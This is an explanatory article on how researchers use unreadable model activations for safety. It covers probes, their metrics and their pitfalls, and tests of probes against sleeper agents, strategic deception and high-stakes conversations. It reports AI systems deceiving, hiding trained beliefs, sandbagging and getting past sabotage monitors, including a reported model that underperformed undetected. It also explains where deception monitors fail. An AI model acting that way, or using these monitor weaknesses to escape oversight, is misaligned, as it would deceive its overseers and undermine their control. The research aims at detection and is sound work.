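# Using AI model representations that humans cannot read for safety work

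## What an opaque representation is and what safety work asks of it

A large language model converts text into numbers, does arithmetic on them and converts the result back into text. People who check such models for safety have mostly studied the text that goes in and comes out. The numbers in between can be inspected too, since whoever runs the model can record them all exactly, but most come with no description that a person can read. Researchers use them anyway, to trace the causes of odd behaviour and to raise an alarm when a model may be doing something harmful. How much can these methods achieve when nobody knows what a given pattern of numbers means?

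### From text to activations

The model cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting list of numbers for each one. These lists then pass through a stack of layers, dozens of them in a large model. Each layer computes an updated list for every token, called the token's activation at that layer. In a real model this list has thousands of entries, but four are enough to show the arithmetic.

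Nearly all current language models are transformers, an architecture in which each layer adds to the list it receives. Two components do the adding. Attention brings in information from other tokens in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) reworks the information at one token's position. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the result as a sum, leaving out a rescaling step:

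$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the starting list and $h_\ell$ is the activation after layer $\ell$. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Suppose a toy model starts a token at (1, 0, 0, 2). In the first layer, attention adds (0, 1, −1, 0) and the MLP adds (1, 0, 2, −1), so the activation after that layer is (2, 1, 1, 1).

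The third entry of that list probably means nothing on its own. No operation in the residual stream singles out individual entries, so the model can store a piece of information in any weighted combination of them. Researchers therefore look for directions. A direction is a fixed list of weights, one for each entry of the activation. The activation's projection on the direction is the sum of its entries, each multiplied by its weight. With the weights (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the toy activation gives 1 − 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5. Another text might produce the activation (0, 2, 1, 0), whose projection is −0.5. If the projection is high whenever the model is about to refuse a request and low otherwise, the direction measures something connected with refusal. A probe is a small classifier, often just a direction and a cut-off, that researchers train on activations to predict a label.

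Loosely, a representation is any pattern in the activations that carries information about something. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) sets a stricter standard, taken from earlier work by Harding. The pattern must carry information that a probe can detect. The model must also use that information, so removing it should make the model worse at its task. Finally, the pattern must be able to misrepresent what it is about. In the toy case, an experimenter could add twice the direction to the second text's activation, which changes (0, 2, 1, 0) to (1, 1, 2, 1) and raises the projection from −0.5 to 1.5. If the model then refuses a harmless request, the pattern has misrepresented that request.

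A representation can meet every part of this standard and still be opaque, meaning that no reliable human-readable description of it is available.

### Three ways to be unreadable

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found a direction in real models that can steer them towards or away from refusing. People know what this direction is for because they chose its label, but nobody can read its weights to tell whether it tracks the decision to refuse, alarming words in the request, or some mixture that happened to line up with refusal in the examples. Barez and colleagues discuss this case and add that such a direction need not be the only representation of refusal in the model, or a complete one.

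A feature that a machine has found is opaque for a different reason: it never had a label. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries, called features, from a large learned dictionary. People describe these features afterwards, if at all. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical feature that responds to a dishonest promise, a musical phrase that seems about to resolve but doesn't, an exception that changes how a legal rule reads, and a late step in a computer program that changes its output. The obvious description is "expectation violation", but this may be only roughly right, because the model may be using a sharper distinction that the phrase doesn't capture.

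In the most extreme case, a model would use a distinction for which humans have no adequate concept. Pierucci and colleagues call this a xeno-representation. Their examples from language models are hypothetical, and the nearest real precedent they offer comes from smell. Researchers trained a network to place odour molecules on a learned map, the Principal Odor Map, which also predicts receptor, neural and behavioural responses across distantly related animal species. People have no compact vocabulary for many of the distinctions such a map can represent. This is a fairly weak precedent for language models, because they learn mostly from text that people wrote. Pierucci and colleagues expect a large overlap with human concepts for that reason.

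In practice it is hard to know why a feature resists description. It might have a good description that nobody has found, it might have none, or it might be an artefact of the method. Barez and colleagues warn that many extracted features may be illusory or play no causal part in the model's computation. Pierucci and colleagues propose three criteria for sorting candidates. The structure should recur across prompts and datasets, changing it should have reproducible effects that random changes of the same size do not have, and attempts to label it should keep failing or disagreeing while the structure itself remains stable. They accept that a candidate may later turn out to have an ordinary meaning, because the criteria would filter out artefacts but cannot show whether no word exists for a feature or nobody has thought of one yet.

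### Leads and predictions

Safety researchers want two different things from these representations, and the standards of success differ a lot.

One use of these representations is as a source of leads. A pattern in the activations suggests something to investigate, and the researcher then checks it by other means. For example, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduces a tool that turns activations into text. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages for no apparent reason, and the tool's explanations helped researchers find the training data that caused it. Once they had the data, it hardly mattered whether every explanation had been accurate.

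A lead succeeds if it brings a person to a true finding that they confirm independently of the representation and would otherwise have missed or found much later. Checking the last condition requires comparing what people find with and without the representation. Anthropic made such a comparison using a model that its researchers had trained to have a hidden motivation. An auditor without access to the training data that implanted the motivation uncovered it 12% to 15% of the time with the new tool, and less than 3% of the time without it, even with other tools for inspecting the model's internals. Anthropic interprets the result cautiously because the test is a toy version of the real problem. Still, a method that fails this often can be well worth having if each failure takes up only an auditor's time.

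The same success rate would be far too low for an alarm. The other use of opaque representations is prediction, which means computing a score from the activations to forecast or flag what the model does, often without anyone looking at the individual case. The score has to be right on cases that were not used to build it, and right often enough to act on.

A monitor's false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags, and its false negative rate is the share of harmful cases it misses. Suppose two harmful cases score 0.9 and 0.6, and three harmless ones score 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. With the cut-off at 0.5, the monitor catches both harmful cases and wrongly flags one of the three harmless ones. Raising the cut-off to 0.8 removes the false alarm but makes the monitor miss one of the two harmful cases.

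When researchers want a single number that does not depend on the cut-off, they usually use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of harmful cases caught against the false positive rate as the cut-off moves. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. In the example, the harmful case scores higher in five of the six such pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. When harm is rare, an alarm with a high AUROC can still be useless. If one request in 100,000 is harmful, a false positive rate of 1% means about a thousand false alarms for each harmful request.

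A predictor also has to beat a text-only baseline, which is a method that uses only the model's input and output text. Barez and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Karvonen and colleagues in which tools for reading activations gave no advantage over the transcript alone in predicting how a model would behave in altered situations.

### Does anyone need to understand the pattern?

Much research on model internals rests on a hope that Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the principle of explanatory optimism. In its strong form, the principle is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of a system such as a neural network, at least given enough time, good explanations and memory aids. In its weak form, this is true of most of the important behaviour. The opposite would be a model full of what they call alien concepts, which matter to its computation but which people could not translate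 into terms they understand, however hard they tried.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider the weak form a precondition for the project of explaining networks to people, but they say they offer no argument that it is true. It is also not yet precise enough to test, because it covers only systems within some "explanatory complexity class" that they leave to future work to define.

Pierucci and colleagues give two reasons for doubt. The first is a counting argument. If each of the four entries in the toy activation could take only two values, there would be 16 possible activations and 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways to divide them into two groups. Real models have far more possible states, and short descriptions can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible divisions. But nearly all of those divisions are arbitrary and useless to any model, so the argument shows only that alien concepts are possible. Which divisions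 a trained model does use is an empirical question, as they say.

Their other reason, which is more troubling for explanatory optimism, is that the methods used to find familiar concepts such as refusal, sentiment and truth would return mostly familiar concepts whatever else was in the model. Probes need labels that people supply, and researchers tend to judge even machine-found features by whether someone can name them. The successes so far are therefore poor evidence that models are built from familiar concepts, though they aren't evidence against it.

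One could also argue that safety work does not need to settle the matter. Pierucci and colleagues distinguish identifying a representation from interpreting it, since researchers can locate a pattern, measure it and test what happens when they change it without being able to say what it means. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, has built a research programme around explanations that no person needs to read. If a score reliably separates harmful from harmless behaviour, an operator can act on it without knowing what it measures.

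Researchers differ on how well they must understand an opaque representation to use it reliably for safety work. Barez and colleagues argue that when a probe signals deception, researchers still need to intervene on the model to find out whether the signal is a false alarm. They also hold that researchers must explain the mechanism to show that a model lacks some capability, or to give guarantees that extend beyond tested inputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think monitoring or steering a model may need a less exact explanation than a guarantee does. The central problem is distribution shift, the difference between the data a probe was trained on and the data it is used on. Researchers can measure how well a detector performs under any shift they know how to construct. For other shifts, it would help a great deal to know what the detector responds to, but an opaque representation does not provide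 that.

### The decline of readable reasoning

For some time, an easier option was to have a monitor read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning that recent models write out before they answer. According to Gizmodo, a 2025 paper co-written by OpenAI researchers and others called this method valuable but "fragile".

OpenAI released GPT‑6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT‑5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

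These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors. The company found no sign of hidden messages inside innocent-looking text, and in its evaluations Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions. This is somewhat reassuring, but OpenAI later added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. The company concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

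Model design may also make reasoning harder to read. Astra uses a looped transformer, which runs text through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before it writes anything. Whatever a model works out inside such a loop exists only as activations until it writes the next token. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were less alarmed by the effect on Astra than by the possibility that other companies might copy the technique and take it further, until people could not follow a model's reasoning at all.

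## Training a probe on a model's activations

A probe takes its input from the activations, so it can work even when a model writes down little of its reasoning. To build one, a researcher chooses a property to detect and collects some texts that have it and some that lack it. The researcher then runs the texts through the model, records the activations at one layer and fits weights that separate the two groups. Finally, the researcher chooses a cut-off for the probe's score and tests the probe on new texts. This takes little computing, but *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that people must first define the property precisely enough to collect good examples of it.

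### From labelled texts to a score

Write $x$ for the activation, $w$ for the list of weights and $b$ for a single number called the offset. A linear probe computes

$$\text{score} = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

$w \cdot x$ is the projection of the activation $x$ onto the direction $w$. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, with 0 mapped to 0.5.

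The simplest way to find the weights is to average the activations in each group and subtract one average from the other. Suppose activations have only two entries, and that texts with the property average (2, 1) while texts without it average (0, 1). The difference gives $w$ = (2, 0). The midpoint between the averages is (1, 1). Its dot product with $w$ is 2, so setting $b$ = −2 gives the midpoint a score of 0.5. A new text with the activation (1.6, 3) gets 2 × 1.6 + 0 × 3 − 2 = 1.2. The sigmoid of 1.2 is about 0.77, so the probe flags the text. The 3 in the second position is far from both averages, but it has no effect because the two averages are the same there.

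This method does not require knowing what either entry stands for, or reading the thousands of weights that the same subtraction produces in a real model.

Logistic regression uses the same formula but gradually adjusts $w$ and $b$ to reduce the total penalty over the training texts. The penalty for each text is −ln(score) if it has the property and −ln(1 − score) if it doesn't, so a score of 0.77 gives a penalty of 0.26 in the first case and 1.46 in the second. This method usually needs more data than subtracting averages, but it can make use of entries that rise and fall together within a group, for instance by using one to cancel the noise in another. It also makes the score behave more like a probability. The 0.77 in the example can't be read as a 77% chance, because doubling both $w$ and $b$ would raise it to 0.92 without changing any decision.

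A cut-off of 0.5 is rarely right in practice. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, uses a cut-off at which 1% of a model's replies to ordinary instructions would raise an alarm. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) instead minimised a weighted sum of the two error rates, giving the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic. They chose the cut-off on one set of prompts and tested it on other kinds of prompt, because a cut-off tuned to the test data would look better than it is.

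### Layer, token and labels

The instructions used to produce the contrasting examples seem to affect a probe's performance far more than the researcher's other choices. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 deception probes on a 9-billion-parameter model, varying four things. The pair of instructions that made the model "honest" or "dishonest" in the training examples accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance. The layer accounted for 2.7%, the set of facts in the examples for 2.5% and the choice of tokens for 0.6%. This suggests that effort is better spent on defining the two groups of examples than on the rest of the set-up. However, they tried only three layers, so the result doesn't show that any layer will do.

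Most people end up using a layer somewhere in the middle of the model. They usually train a probe at each of several layers and keep the one that does best on examples left out of training. This method can pick a poor layer if those examples resemble the training data too closely. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) rebuilt eight published probes. The method picked layers 4 and 5 for two of them, but the researchers chose layers 22 and 36 instead, based on a separate set of role-play examples.

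The choice of token depends on when the information becomes available. A probe on the last token of a prompt can flag a problem before the model writes anything. To judge a whole reply, researchers can average the probe's scores across its tokens or probe the end-of-turn marker, which is identical in every example. Cooney and colleagues add a follow-up question, "did you lie in the last message?", and train the probe on the activation at the model's yes or no. That answer may also be a lie, and their training examples include such cases.

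A linear probe can only separate activations with a flat boundary, while a small neural network can learn a curved one. An attention probe learns which tokens should count most towards the score. So far, the gains over linear probes are fairly small on short texts, but how a probe combines its scores across tokens matters more on long ones. Trained networks also vary with their random starting weights, so Kramár and colleagues train many and keep those that do best on validation data.

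Published probes have used between two and about 130,000 labeled texts. People write some of the examples, and a language model can generate or label the rest. More examples do not always produce a better probe, because if the labels correlate with another property of the texts, the probe may learn that property instead.

### Learning a direction without labels

Labels are hardest to get for questions that people cannot answer themselves. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which needs no labels. CCS uses the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

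The method takes a yes/no question and writes it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and records the model's activation for each version. From every "Yes" activation it subtracts the average of all the "Yes" activations, and it treats the "No" activations likewise, which removes the difference that comes merely from the word at the end. A linear probe then assigns each version a probability of being true, $p^+$ and $p^-$, and training minimises this quantity, averaged over all the questions:

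$$\left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The squared bracket penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. If the probe gives 0.9 and 0.2, the bracket contributes 0.01 and the other term 0.04, for a total loss of 0.05. Without the other term, a probe could achieve a perfect result by answering 0.5 to everything, but the term raises the loss for that answer to 0.25.

On ten datasets, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with incorrectly answered questions. Most models were unaffected, but the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy on that model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The result was exciting in 2022 because CCS seemed to find correct answers in a model's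 activations even when the model wrote wrong ones.

This reading had two problems. First, the formula is the same if true and false swap places, so CCS finds two groups without determining which one is true. Burns and colleagues reported whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy, which still requires labels, although they sketched a way to avoid this. The second problem is more serious. Other properties besides truth also flip between the two versions of a question. If a prompt mentions somebody's opinion, then "agrees with that person" flips too and satisfies the formula just as well. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) cites work from 2023 showing that, once the yes/no wording is removed, the feature CCS finds is not necessarily knowledge.

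Researchers still test the idea. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) compares CCS with random directions as a floor and a labelled probe as a ceiling. It also includes a simpler related method that uses the direction along which the yes/no differences vary most. But most probes proposed for safety work use labels, and the difficulty with these is that they may not generalize from their training texts to the cases that matter.

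### Planted backdoors

In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a probe that generalized surprisingly well. They used "sleeper agents", which are models deliberately trained to misbehave on a cue. One of these wrote normal code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it gave 2024. The task was to predict from the prompt alone whether the model would insert security holes.

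The training set had two texts in which a human asks "Are you a helpful AI?" The assistant answers "yes" in one and "no" in the other. The researchers subtracted the middle-layer activation at the "yes" from the one at the "no" to get the probe's direction. The resulting probe had an AUROC of 99.3%. Its scores stayed low for 2024-dated questions about other subjects, so it wasn't simply detecting the year.

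The same method found nothing in the model without a backdoor, as it should, but the other controls make the result less impressive. Questions with an obvious true answer and no connection to helpfulness gave AUROCs of up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. Random directions did poorly on average, and picking out the best one required the test labels. Still, a random direction should be very unlikely to do this well unless the difference between the two kinds of prompt dominates the activations, and in the middle layers that difference was the largest source of variation among coding questions. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that the training that planted the backdoor may have caused this, in which case a model that became deceptive in some other way might not show it.

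### Strategic deception

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) studied models that deceive in pursuit of a goal, for instance by concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a safety evaluation. They trained their probe on much simpler data. They inserted short factual statements as the model's replies, using each statement once under an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once under an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest one. They left out the last five tokens, so the text might end at "The blue whale is the", before it becomes clear whether the statement is true. Because the replies are identical in both groups, logistic regression can separate the model's activations only by something that the instruction changed.

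According to Natarajan and colleagues, this probe reached AUROCs above 0.96 on tests such as the insider trading test. The original study also reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a false positive rate of 1%. When Cooney and colleagues rebuilt the probe, they could reproduce that figure only by copying what looks like a mistake in the published code. The probe's score for a reply is the average over its tokens, but the code set the cut-off from individual token scores pooled across all replies. With the cut-off set from the scores of whole replies, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive replies.

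The bigger problem is that the direction often doesn't transfer to other datasets. On the 9-billion-parameter model, Natarajan and colleagues found that a probe of this kind averaged an AUROC of 0.689 over ten deception datasets. On one in which models lie under pressure about facts they know, it scored 0.374, which is worse than guessing. Probes trained on examples from the test dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Such probes can exploit quirks of their dataset, but their scores suggest that the activations contained the information and that instructed dishonesty was the wrong training data for finding it. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that developers should decide which kind of deception worries them and train a probe for that.

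Cooney and colleagues tested the probe on lies that models were trained to tell, with no instruction to lie. They fine-tuned 13 models to hold a hidden belief and deny it. One assumes every user is a woman and chooses French grammar accordingly, but claims not to know the user's gender when asked. The probe's balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, dropped from a median of 0.85 on instructed lies to 0.52, where chance is 0.5. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, because lies still tended to score higher than honest answers. Part of the failure was therefore that the cut-off for calling an answer a lie no longer suited the scores.

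Their probe on the follow-up question held up somewhat better, at 0.65. *Telling FIBS* (2026) also uses probes on follow-up questions, to test for sabotage by AI agents. In one of its two settings, BashArena, the probe had a higher AUROC than every text-based monitor on the same steps, including monitors built on recent models such as GPT‑6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5.

Asking about the lie does not always work, however. von Klinski and colleagues had models answer as characters such as a flat-earther, then inserted true and false answers under the same character's instructions. On Llama 3.3 70B, the follow-up probe's AUROC fell to 0.328 and that of the honest-or-dishonest probe from 2025 fell to 0.438. MacDiarmid's two-text probe scored 0.325, although it was built to detect something else. A new probe with no special architecture reached 0.976. Its training data was mostly plain true and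 false statements, plus questions where the instructions demanded the wrong answer, so following instructions did not always mean answering truthfully.

### High-stakes conversations

Training examples can also be much closer to what the probe is meant to detect. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, looked for conversations where a model's response could lead to serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. GPT‑4o invented situations, wrote user messages for them in varied styles and languages, and rated the stakes from 1 to 10. The researchers removed messages with ambiguous middle ratings and messages whose stakes were obvious from single words, then trained probes on layer 31 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

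On six outside datasets, including medical notes and mental health conversations, the probes averaged an AUROC above 0.91. They did about as well as a separate language model of 8 to 12 billion parameters reading the text, and used roughly a millionth of the compute because the activations already exist. An attention probe did only slightly better than one that averaged over tokens, and a probe on only the last token did consistently badly. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language model.

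The probe's errors suggest that it reacted partly to wording. It flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", but not when the researchers deleted "emergency". Respectable wording made it miss prompts it should have flagged, such as one that advocated "responsible money laundering". GPT‑4o also labelled the test data, so the AUROC partly measures agreement with GPT‑4o, though the researchers' own labels matched GPT‑4o's well on a sample.

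Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the kind of conversation the probe would monitor improved it noticeably, and with more examples it outperformed the best prompted language model. Google has since put probes for detecting cyberattack requests into its Gemini products. A company can keep collecting such examples from its real traffic, but Cooney and colleagues note that there are no real examples of a highly capable model lying strategically about its own goals.

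## Checking what a probe has learned to detect

A probe's accuracy is the share of cases in which its decision matches the label. A probe can have high accuracy by detecting anything that correlates with the label in the test data, even if it isn't the property the researcher had in mind. Suppose a dataset has 100 lies and 100 true statements, and 90 of the lies and 10 of the true statements are about money. A probe that detects only whether a statement is about money flags 90 of the lies and passes 90 of the true statements, so its accuracy is 90%. On new data where half of the lies and half of the true statements are about money, the same probe's accuracy is 50%, which is no better than chance.

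Researchers can't rely on training to avoid such shortcuts. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) proves that a probe can put weight on an unrelated feature even when the intended feature alone would separate the two groups perfectly. This can happen if the unrelated feature predicts the label for only a few special examples. In experiments, *Probing the Probes* (2025) found that probes often reached high accuracy while relying heavily on features that merely correlated with the concept.

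### Breaking the correlation

The most direct check is to build data in which the suspected shortcut no longer predicts the label. Researchers can test the probe on such data to see whether its accuracy falls, or train it on such data so that the shortcut doesn't help it. *Telling FIBS* built much of its training set by taking conversations that contained an honest or a dishonest answer and adding a question about whether that answer was accurate. It included both "yes" and "no" as replies, so a "yes" is sometimes true and sometimes a lie, and an earlier lie doesn't determine whether the last reply is one.

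*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a simple game to study what happens when two labels agree on every training example. The prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite. Jayabahu used rewards to train a 9-billion-parameter model until it lied to the rival in every test case.

With an ally, the true bit and the answer the model should give are identical, so a probe trained only on ally cases might learn to detect either. On rival cases, this probe had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit, which means it ranked almost every pair in the wrong order. A probe trained on both kinds of case scored 1.000 on the same activations, so a linear probe could still recover the true bit perfectly. Someone who saw only the 0.006 could have wrongly concluded that the model had hidden or lost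 it. The better probe had about twice as many training examples, which may explain part of its advantage. The prompt also states the bit, so the probe may just read a copy of it. Jayabahu does not claim that the same ambiguity caused other deception probes to score below chance, but it is a reason not to treat such scores as evidence that the model has lost the information.

Testing on held-out cases of the same kind as the training data would not have revealed the problem. In another experiment, Jayabahu trained two probes on ally cases, one with the prompt under test and one with a different reference prompt. Both got every held-out ally case right, but on the same rival cases they scored 0.080 and 0.986.

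A test on shifted data can expose only shortcuts that rely on features someone thought to vary. If accuracy holds up when the topic changes, the probe doesn't depend on topic, but it may still depend on tone, length or the style of whichever model wrote the examples.

### Random labels

A flexible probe can also succeed by memorising. In early probing work, researchers often tested whether a model's activations encode grammatical information, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. If the activations identify the word, a probe can learn each word's usual part of speech, and its accuracy is then weak evidence that the model represents grammar.

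To measure this, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them. The paper defines a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Cutting the network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and barely reduced its accuracy on the real labels. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the field, reports the same general pattern of high selectivity for linear probes and low for non-linear ones.

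High selectivity seems to be weaker evidence for safety probes than Barez and colleagues suggest. They take it as a sign that the representation encodes the target property. But the money probe from the start of this section would score 90% on the real labels and about 50% on random ones, because the topic does not help it guess a random label. Its selectivity would be about 40 points even though it detects nothing about lying. Testing with random labels can reveal memorisation, but a probe that relies on a shortcut present in the activations will still pass.

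Low selectivity can also mislead. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a method that looked highly selective on other tests still scored 74.48% on random labels. The paper disputes the usual assumption that such a score must come entirely from the probe and not from information in the activations.

### What the text already gives away

A probe that tracks exactly the right property is still of little use if anyone who reads the conversation can see the same thing. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) raises this problem for the 2025 probe trained on instructed honesty and dishonesty. The deception in the probe's test data was visible in the transcript or the chain of thought. The probe also reacted partly to scenarios that were merely about deception.

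The same paper describes a measure designed for this situation, the black-to-white boost. Researchers run a monitor that reads only text, run it again with the probe's scores added, and count the improvement as the probe's value. Two equally accurate probes can differ on this measure. Suppose the text monitor catches 80 of 100 lies and each probe catches 85. A probe that catches the same 80 lies as the monitor can add at most 5, while one that catches 15 of the 20 lies the monitor missed can add 15.

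Even a real gain may not come from reading the activations. A tool that works on a model's internals may just be a better way to elicit information that skilled questioning would also have drawn out. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* credits the Pando project with naming this the elicitation confounder. Pando controls for it by comparing models trained to explain themselves faithfully, to give no explanation, or to give a distracting rule.

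In *Telling FIBS*, probes clearly outperformed text monitors at a strict cut-off. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe on the largest Qwen model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after a hidden task began than a monitor built on the language model Kimi K3 did. However, the monitor could not see the agent's reasoning, so this comparison does not show how a chain-of-thought monitor would have done.

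The same researchers also built a test in which the transcript is designed not to reveal which model is lying. Two models deny having the same hidden goal, but only one is lying. With the reasoning removed, their transcripts have the same structure, yet the probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995. This is strong evidence that activations can contain information about honesty that the transcript lacks. But across eight models with hidden goals, a much simpler method did as well as the probe. The researchers asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities of it admitting and denying a lie. This score had a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe. The information was often available in these models' output probabilities, so extracting it did not require a probe.

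### Does the original computation matter?

A monitor can use the activations from the run in which the model generated its answer, or those from the same model rereading the finished conversation. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) measures how much using the original activations helps.

Their main task used forum posts by people who asked whether they had behaved badly. The user hinted at one of two answers, A or B, and a model then chose one without writing any reasoning. The researchers also ran the model on each post without the hint. They kept the cases in which the model had given the hinted answer, and the monitor had to predict whether the model would have answered differently without the hint.

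The researchers used a small set of extra trainable weights inside the model as the monitor. These weights switch on only after the exchange has ended, so they cannot affect it, and they can draw on activations from every layer and token. As a check, the researchers added a random direction to one model's activations in some cases and subtracted it in others. The monitor learned to tell the two cases apart, which it could not have done from the text.

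They then trained separate monitors on the original run and on three altered versions of it:

- a paraphrase of the post with the same meaning
- the exact text packed into a single user message
- the exact conversation, preceded by a system message explaining that it was a replay

All the monitors had to predict what happened in the original run. The table shows their AUROCs, averaged over five training runs, along with two simpler baselines: the gap between the log-probabilities of the two answers in the original run, and the model's untrained reply to the monitor's question.

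| Source of the prediction | Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 32B | Gemma 4 12B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Replay with a system message | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Same text in one message | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Paraphrase | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Answer probabilities | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Asking the model | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

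The original run gave the best average on every model, but its largest advantage over the strongest altered version was 0.014. On the smaller Gemma model, the 95% confidence intervals for the original run's advantage over the two same-text versions included zero. The paraphrase did much worse, so the exact wording mattered considerably more than the original activations.

In a second task, an agent reviewed proposed code changes, and the contributor's notes contained a planted instruction to accept. Only the two smaller models gave a usable mix of outcomes. Monitors trained on the original run scored 0.94 on Qwen and 0.80 on Gemma, about 0.01 above the replay on both. The answer probabilities were nearly useless on Qwen, at 0.56, but scored 0.82 on Gemma. That was slightly above every trained monitor, though the difference was within the margin of error.

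The original run helped more on difficult cases, which Oldfield and colleagues identified as posts where a paraphrase changed the answer the model gave without a hint. All the methods did worse on these posts, and the AUROC of the answer probabilities was up to 0.275 lower than on the others. Monitors trained on the original run still had the highest average on all four models, often by a larger margin than before. They also had an advantage when they were given only the run without the hint and had to predict whether adding one would change the answer.

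These results suggest that an operator who failed to save the activations could replay the transcript through the same model and lose fairly little. They don't show that activations add almost nothing to text. Each altered version still gives the monitor the same model's activations, and a model that rereads the same words presumably recomputes much of what it computed the first time. To find out whether the text alone is enough, researchers would have to give it to a different model.

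Oldfield and colleagues also cite an experiment by Ashuach and colleagues in which a probe predicted whether a model would answer a question correctly. The probe kept much of its performance when it was given only activations from a description of the nouns and entities in the question. A probe that seems to detect a model's uncertainty may therefore be responding partly to the question's topic.

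### Adding and removing the direction

None of these checks tests whether the model uses what the probe detects. To find out, researchers change the activations and watch the behaviour. Removing a direction $w$ from an activation $x$ means subtracting the part of $x$ that lies along it:

$$x' = x - \frac{w \cdot x}{w \cdot w}\, w$$

Removing the component along the earlier probe direction (2, 0) changes the activation (1.6, 3) to (0, 3). The model then continues its computation from the altered activation. Researchers can also add a multiple of the direction to the activation, and they should compare either change with a random change of the same size.

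If removing the direction makes the model lie less, the direction plays some part in the behaviour, but its label could still be wrong. The 2022 proof implies that a probe's direction can mix the intended feature with an unrelated one. Removing the direction takes away some of both, and either could be responsible for the change. If the behaviour doesn't change, the result is also ambiguous, because the model may hold the same information in another direction.

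*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compares what a truth probe relies on with what affects the model's answer when Gemma 2 9B judges factual statements under an instruction to deceive. The researchers ranked sparse autoencoder features by how closely each lined up with the probe's direction, and separately by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each. The top 100 features in the two rankings had 12 in common, compared with about 0.6 expected by chance. The probe's direction was clearly related to the answer, but most of the features closest to that direction were not among those with the most influence on the answer.

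This would be a serious defect in a tool for changing the model's behaviour, but a less serious one in a detector. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) points out that a feature could be a side product of deception and still help to detect it. But the side product might disappear, for instance after further training, while the deception remains.

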